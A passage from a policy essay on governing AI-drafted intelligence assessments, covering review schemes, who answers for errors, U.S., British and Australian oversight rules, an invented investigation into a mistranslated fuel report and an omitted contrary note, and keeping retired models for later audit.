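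The last row depends on the agency changing how it tailors assessments. The system stops writing fresh sentences for each official. Instead, analysts, or a model whose work they check, write about five passages on consequences for each assessment, for example on fuel prices, trade and naval operations. A reviewer approves each passage once, in ten minutes, and the system may assemble versions only from approved passages. Each passage then serves about eight officials. Errors become rarer, because there are 150 passages to get wrong instead of 1,200, but each error reaches about eight officials. The average is therefore the same as for full review, at about a third of the hours.

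This would probably be the best arrangement for most of an agency's output. It would work less well for an official with an unusual problem, who would either get a passage written for eight people or wait ten minutes or more for somebody to approve a new one. The system would also still choose and order the passages, so the agency would need to compare assessments across readers to detect a drift in emphasis.

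The arrangements correspond to two kinds of supervision that people in this field often confuse. In human-in-the-loop review, a person approves each output before it goes out. According to SCSP's summary of its event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued for this so that analysts can experiment freely while policymakers never see unrefined output. The blogger at LegalTech Monitor expects a move to "human-on-the-loop" supervision, in which officers oversee teams of AI agents and step in when something looks wrong. There are few enough assessments and passages for a person to approve every one. People can reasonably supervise the assembly of 1,200 versions from them without approving each one, provided that somebody reads the flags.

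Any scheme based on risk needs somebody to rank the risks, and the ranking is itself a forecast. Agencies tend to be surprised by subjects they had considered quiet, and those subjects go unreviewed when review is based on risk. A superior who wants to keep an awkward assessment from close review could also have it ranked as routine. Agencies could guard against both problems by drawing part of the random sample from the lowest category, and by letting any analyst move an assessment up but requiring a second signature to move it down. This would take perhaps an hour a day.

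## Assigning responsibility and investigating errors

Even with the best of these review arrangements, about four serious errors reach officials every five days. When one of these errors leads to a bad decision, ministers and inspectors will ask who was responsible. An agency that has not settled this beforehand will probably blame whoever handled the document last.

### Three meanings of accountability

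People use "accountable" to mean three things. Answering for a judgement means defending it when an official challenges it and correcting it when it proves wrong. Explaining a judgement means showing how it came about, from the sources to the final wording. Bearing the consequences means losing something, such as a post, a clearance or a contract.

An analyst who writes an assessment by hand can often defend its conclusions, explain how it was produced and be held accountable for it. When AI writes the assessment, these responsibilities are split between people. If a minister asks why the agency expects Norvia to close the Kessel Strait, the analyst who signed the assessment can defend the estimate but may not know why the system retrieved one report and missed another. An engineer may know why but have no view on Norvia's intentions. The model can write a plausible account of its reasoning,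 but the agency cannot dismiss it or revoke its clearance if the assessment is wrong.

Consequences should depend on how somebody did the work. If an analyst correctly judges 20 events to be 65% likely, about seven of them will still not happen. Disciplining the analyst for those seven would teach the whole office to hedge by writing "realistic possibility". Punishing people for unwelcome conclusions, as seems to have happened to Mike Collins, is worse.

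### What each role answers for

This division would give each person responsibility for what they can control:

| Role | Answers for | Must be able to explain | Consequences of careless or dishonest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who signs | Key judgements, probabilities and confidence levels | The evidence for each judgement and the reason for each change to the draft | Retraining or discipline |
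| Manager who approves | Workload, deadlines and any wording the manager changed | Why the assessment went out when it did | Loss of the power to approve, or discipline |
| Owner of the system | Retrieval, access rules, error rates and logs | How the system found and selected the material | Suspension of the system, and discipline for hiding a known fault |
| Company that supplies the model | The model's documented behaviour and notice of changes | What changed between versions | Penalties or loss of the contract |
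| Official who queries the system alone | The question, the decision and how they describe the answer to others | What they relied on | Political, as for any other decision |

The system's owner is the named person inside the agency who decides how it runs. This role is new, and agencies could easily leave it vacant by spreading the work among a technology office, a contractor and a committee. The owner is responsible for errors with a common cause. For example, if 15 of 20 reviewers miss a deleted dissent, the process requires more than people can do, whereas a miss by only one is probably that reviewer's fault.

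The company bears less responsibility than its technical importance suggests. It can reasonably be held responsible for telling the agency that a model handles contradictory evidence well when its own tests showed otherwise, but not for a judgement about Norvia in reports it may never see.

### A chatbot reply that nobody reviewed

In the earlier example, 200 officials asked a total of 1,000 questions a day and the chatbot passed 100 of them to analysts. Nobody would review the other 900 replies before an official read them. If 4% of those replies still contained an error after the automatic checks, officials would receive 36 faulty replies a day.

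| Who answers for the reply | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The official who asked | Knows why the question matters | Cannot see the reports, so cannot find the error |
| A duty analyst who reads replies afterwards | Knows the subject and can send a correction | At five minutes each, 900 replies take 75 hours, and the correction may arrive after the meeting |
| The company | Knows the model best | Has no knowledge of the evidence |
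| The owner of the system | Can measure errors, change settings and switch the system off | Has no expert view of the subject |
| Nobody, with a warning label | Cheap and candid | Leaves the official with no one to ask |

Standing orders in medicine are a useful precedent. A doctor signs a protocol that lets nurses vaccinate patients the doctor never meets. The doctor specifies in it who may and may not have the vaccine, and is accountable for it. A senior official in the agency could sign a similar document for the chatbot, setting out which kinds of question it may answer, what it must refuse, its error rate in testing and when the approval expires.

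This works when the chatbot quotes or summarises finished intelligence. The analyst who signed the original assessment answers for the judgement, and the owner answers for the choice of passages and any distortion in the summary. An analyst could read a tenth of the replies afterwards in about seven and a half hours, which would show whether the error rate still matched the rate assumed at approval.

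A standing approval works badly when the chatbot makes a new judgement. The head of an agency could take responsibility for such replies, as leaders do for much work they have never seen. But if a minister read that there was a 40% chance of higher fuel prices and asked why the figure was not 20%, the head would have to send the question to an analyst who had never considered it. The agency would then be working out its reasons after the minister had read the conclusion, which is another argument for letting only analysts use the judging setting.

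### The American rules before June 2026

The 2004 reform law predates language models, but its division of responsibility still works. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to put someone in charge of keeping finished intelligence objective. That person cannot take a direct part in producing any specific product, but must regularly review products in detail and report to Congress each year. A separate provision creates an ombudsman, who can counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes and open inquiries into politicisation or biased reporting.

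Both provisions leave gaps when AI writes the assessments. The law covers finished intelligence products but does not specify whether a chatbot's reply counts as one, so an agency could decide that it does not and leave replies out of the annual reviews. The ombudsman serves analysts, who may notice and complain when a colleague slants an assessment. But a chatbot's reply may reach an official without any analyst seeing it, and an official who receives a strange reply has no obvious right to take it to the ombudsman.

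Congress passed a law on AI in the intelligence agencies in December 2022 and amended it a year later, according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 3334m*. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies for acquiring and using AI. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, the policies must cover documentation for third-party tools, testing for weaknesses, and keeping track of linked systems when a model changes. A president can withdraw a memorandum but cannot repeal the statute.

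In October 2024, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited agencies from using AI to produce and disseminate reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warnings that let readers recognise this. The framework also presumed that using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence was "high-impact", which triggered further duties, including a risk assessment, realistic testing, steps against over-reliance and clear human accountability.

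The word "solely" left an obvious loophole, because a lawyer could argue that an analysis no longer rests only on AI once a reviewer has corrected one date in an AI draft. The prohibition also covered using AI "with the intent or purpose" of issuing unlabelled analysis, so it might not apply to an agency whose software dropped the label by accident.

The framework also prohibited agencies from using AI to infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, except for a lawful and justified reason. A system that profiled a minister as anxious based on reading logs, and softened its wording accordingly, would have needed such a reason.

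The framework's accountability rules, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), required agencies to identify who assesses risks and to hold developers, operators and users accountable for their contributions. They also covered incident reports and whistleblower protection. Chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, but the waiver clause did not cover prohibited uses. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports a looser rule at the Department of Homeland Security, whose chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in its directive, including prohibitions.

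### Intelligence Community Directive 505

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the outgoing Director signed in January, three days before the change of administration, applies only to the intelligence agencies. Under it, staff remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's recommendations. The agencies must register their models, audit them periodically, and trace data from input to output as far as practicable.

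The directive's labelling rule is broader than the framework's. Recipients must be told, for example through a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless operational needs, security or the protection of sources prevents it. Under this wording, an AI-written text would still need a label after someone corrected one date in it. The rule also matters when officials share text, because the official who questions a chatbot knows that a machine replied, but a colleague who receives the pasted answer may not.

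A broad labeling rule can also become useless because, if AI coworkers are built into every analyst's software, as the CIA plans, they will substantially influence almost everything. Readers learn nothing from a label that appears on every page. A more useful label would list what the AI did, such as translating a source or drafting the text, and who reviewed it.

### Did the June 2026 memorandum keep the warning?

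On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a new directive on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". This appears to include the framework, although the new text does not name it. The framework was written to carry out a section of National Security Memorandum-25, issued in October 2024, and Directive 505 describes the two as companion documents.

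The public text contains no rule about warning readers of AI-written analysis. It orders a classified annex and gives the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI, which made the policy due in early September. Either the annex or the policy could contain a replacement rule.

There is, however, weak evidence that the framework survives. In November 2026 the *SI Ethics* page on the intelligence agencies' public website still listed it, as the "SI Framework". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, so a person or software had updated the wording and kept the document on the list. But websites often keep outdated documents.

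Directive 505 is more likely to be in force. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed it in April 2026 with a notice that policies were under review, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in July, with no newer directive on AI. The directive also required the agencies to build the framework's restrictions into their risk rules. The 2024 warning may therefore remain in those rules until someone amends them, even if the White House has withdrawn the original. The June memorandum requires agencies to update their policies to match it, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that new standards were already on the way.

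Based on the public record, a U.S. intelligence assessment written by AI should probably still carry a notice saying so, under a directive whose basis no longer exists. An agency that wanted to stop labelling could find arguments for it.

The memorandum holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, but none of these obligations concerns the accuracy of an assessment. Readers disagree about the memorandum's general direction. The privacy group EPIC sees a loss of safeguards (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026), while Klare sees a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025 (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). EPIC's reading fits better on the labelling of analysis, because an explicit public rule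 has disappeared without a public replacement.

### Who inspects British and Australian assessments

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which sits in the Cabinet Office, issues the British government's most senior intelligence assessments, which staff of the Joint Intelligence Organisation draft. The committee's independence rests more on convention than on statute. After the Iraq war, Lord Butler's 2004 review recommended that the committee's chair be someone demonstrably beyond influence, and therefore probably in their last post. The review found no deliberate distortion and blamed no individual. That may have been fair, but it shows how collective authorship makes it hard to say who is responsible for a judgement.

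Two outside bodies can examine British intelligence. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the agencies and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how agencies use surveillance and other intrusive powers. Neither routinely checks whether an assessment deserved its confidence level. PHIA sets the professional standards for assessments, but it is part of the organisation whose assessments must meet them. In 2024, the CETaS researchers were still asking PHIA to set a threshold for disclosing the use of AI.

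Australia has put more into law. The Office of National Intelligence Act 2018 bars ministers from directing the head of that office on the content of its assessments. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent officer, can demand documents, take sworn evidence and examine whether the office's assessments are independent. The parliamentary committee on intelligence has less power here because the law has long barred it from reviewing the content or conclusions of assessments.

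The Inspector-General is therefore the best placed of these bodies to investigate a false judgement by AI. The office would need staff who can read retrieval logs, and Australian agencies would have to keep those logs. Britain could get much of the same benefit by giving an existing inspector access to the records of AI-written assessments, without asking anyone to reassess the conclusions.

### When a signer only absorbs the blame

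The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. This shields the technology and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447.

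A later case fits the pattern. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber's weak safety management had contributed to the crash. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

An analyst who signs 20 machine-written assessments a day would be in much the same position, and the agency could say truthfully that a human had approved each one. Three things would make the signature mean something:

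- **Time.** The invented review procedure takes 90 minutes for a short assessment. A manager who gives one analyst eight a day is asking for 12 hours of work.
- **Authority to refuse.** A refusal has to stop the assessment. If a superior wants to issue it anyway, the superior's name goes on it in place of the analyst's.
- **Access to sources.** The signer has to be able to open the original reports and question the people who collected them. If a signer lacks clearance for some of the evidence, the sign-off should say so, and somebody who has seen that evidence should sign for it.

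If the agency withholds any of these, responsibility should pass to the person who withheld it. That person is the manager if time ran out, or the superior if a refusal had no effect. Directive 505 gives staff the right to reject AI recommendations "when appropriate", but does not guarantee them time to determine whether rejection is appropriate.

Analysts could use these conditions as an excuse, since almost any analyst can claim afterwards to have been too busy. The signer should therefore have to object before the assessment goes out, by recording that there was not enough time to check it, which would count as a refusal. An analyst who had the time, authority and sources to check the assessment but failed to do so deserves the blame.

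### What the provenance record must hold

Investigators cannot apply any of these rules without evidence of what happened. Besides the model's draft, the final text and the edits that reviewers already store, the provenance record needs at least the following:

- The question, the time, and the retrieved passages, including those the model received and did not use.
- The original reports, with the name and version of any tool that translated, transcribed or selected them.
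- The model's name and version, its settings, the standing instructions and any reader profile.
- The results of the automatic checks.
- The signer's own judgement, written before opening the draft.
- The author of each edit.
- Who signed or refused, how long they took and which sources they opened.
- Every version sent out, who received it and any later correction.

Existing American rules cover some of this. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 sets out how analysts should cite open-source and commercial data, including services that use AI. But citations only show what an assessment used, and investigators also need to see what the system found and ignored.

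The British inquiry into the Iraq war, which reported in 2016, found that MI6 had concluded a month before the invasion that an important source on chemical weapons had been lying, but had not told the prime minister's office. A record's list of recipients can show who needs to hear such news and whether they did, though it cannot make anyone pass the news on.

The record needs protection from the people it might embarrass, so the system's owner should not be able to edit or delete entries, and an inspector should hold a second copy.

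### An invented investigation

On 20 February the agency tells its officials that if Norvia closes the Kessel Strait, Norvia is highly likely (80–90%) to be able to keep it closed for two months, because it has stockpiled 60 days of fuel. The minister buys emergency supplies at a high price. Norvia closes the strait on 10 March and reopens it nine days later, when its fuel runs short.

The early reopening does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because a judgement given a probability of 80–90% should be wrong 10–20% of the time. But a new source shows that Norvia's fuel depot was almost empty in February. The stated reason was false, so the inspector opens an investigation.

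The investigators first compare the text the minister read with the shared core. The two match, which rules out an error in tailoring. The only source cited for the claim about the stockpile is a machine translation of a letter from Norvia's port authority. A linguist checks the original and finds that the depot "is to receive" 60 days of fuel, which the program had mistranslated as "has received".

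The retrieval log then shows a second failure. The search had also found an image analyst's note, dated 12 February, saying that the depot's tanks looked nearly empty. The drafting model received this note and left it out.

The signer's entries show why she missed both errors. Before opening the draft, she wrote "40%, fuel stocks unknown". She then raised the figure to 85%, citing the new report on fuel, which is the kind of reason the review procedure asks for. She opened the translated letter but not the image analyst's note, and spent 25 minutes on the assessment. Her manager had given her six drafts that day, or nine hours of work at 90 minutes each.

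The investigators want to rerun the drafting model on the same passages to find out whether the omission was a fluke, but the agency replaced that model on 1 April. They run its successor 20 times instead, and 19 of the drafts mention the note. This is reassuring about the new model but is not evidence about the old one, so the investigators should reject it if the system's owner offers it as proof that the omission was a rare accident.

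The stored drafts are better evidence. The investigators find 150 earlier drafts by the old model in which one of the retrieved passages contradicted the main judgement. The model left that passage out of 33 of them (22%). They also find that the owner's test before the launch had shown the same fault in 10 of 50 cases, and that the owner had not told the managers or the reviewers.

The largest share of the responsibility therefore falls on the owner, who knew that the model dropped contrary evidence about one time in five. The manager is responsible for a workload that ruled out a proper review. The analyst is responsible for the judgement, so she explains the error to the minister and signs the correction. She also skipped the search for contrary evidence and did not object to the workload, but her share is small. Disciplining her alone would make her the crumple zone, taking the blame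 for failures that were mostly other people's. The company's share depends on whether it had claimed in its documentation that the model reliably reported contrary evidence.

The minister could not have found either error. But according to the cabinet minutes, the minister said that the strait "will" stay closed for two months, which left out the probability, and the minister is responsible for that omission.

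The agency then has to send a correction to the 40 officials on record as having received versions of the assessment, and to the recipients of the 17 chatbot replies that quoted it. The record also shows 212 other documents in which the translation program met the same verb form. A linguist would need about 18 hours to check them at five minutes each, and any of them may have been used to support another published judgement.

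### When the supplier has withdrawn the model

The investigation succeeded without the old model because the agency had kept the drafts. To answer some other questions, such as whether a particular reader profile had caused the omission, the agency would still need the model version that wrote the draft. It would have to run the same passages through that version many times, with and without the profile.

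Keeping a copy of the model is technically easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. The difficulty is commercial, because companies that sell access to a model guard the files closely and retire old versions to free up their computers. An agency could ask for a copy on its own classified network, or for a contract that keeps each version available for a set number of years. It will have less bargaining power once it has built its software around the product.

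American policy protects agencies against some of this dependence. The June memorandum requires contract clauses or other measures to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Directive 505 requires agencies to give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes to their AI that could seriously affect other agencies. Neither requires a company to keep an old version running. The memorandum also directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers quickly, which should reduce dependence on any one supplier but will leave more retired versions behind.

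An agency may also lose the means to re-examine judgements it has already issued if it or its supplier ends their relationship. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to restrict by contract the use of its models for lethal strikes and mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon classified the company as a supply-chain risk. Michael Ellis of the CIA said that his agency would not let private companies dictate how it uses their technology. A government has good reason not to let a supplier decide what its analysts may study, but a supplier also has good reason not to sell for purposes it considers wrong.

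The memorandum makes such breaks more likely. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that agency heads must end contracts with companies that show a pattern of conduct at odds with the policy. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, including for test and evaluation, and an investigation might qualify for one. A year may be too short, because some false judgements take much longer to discover.
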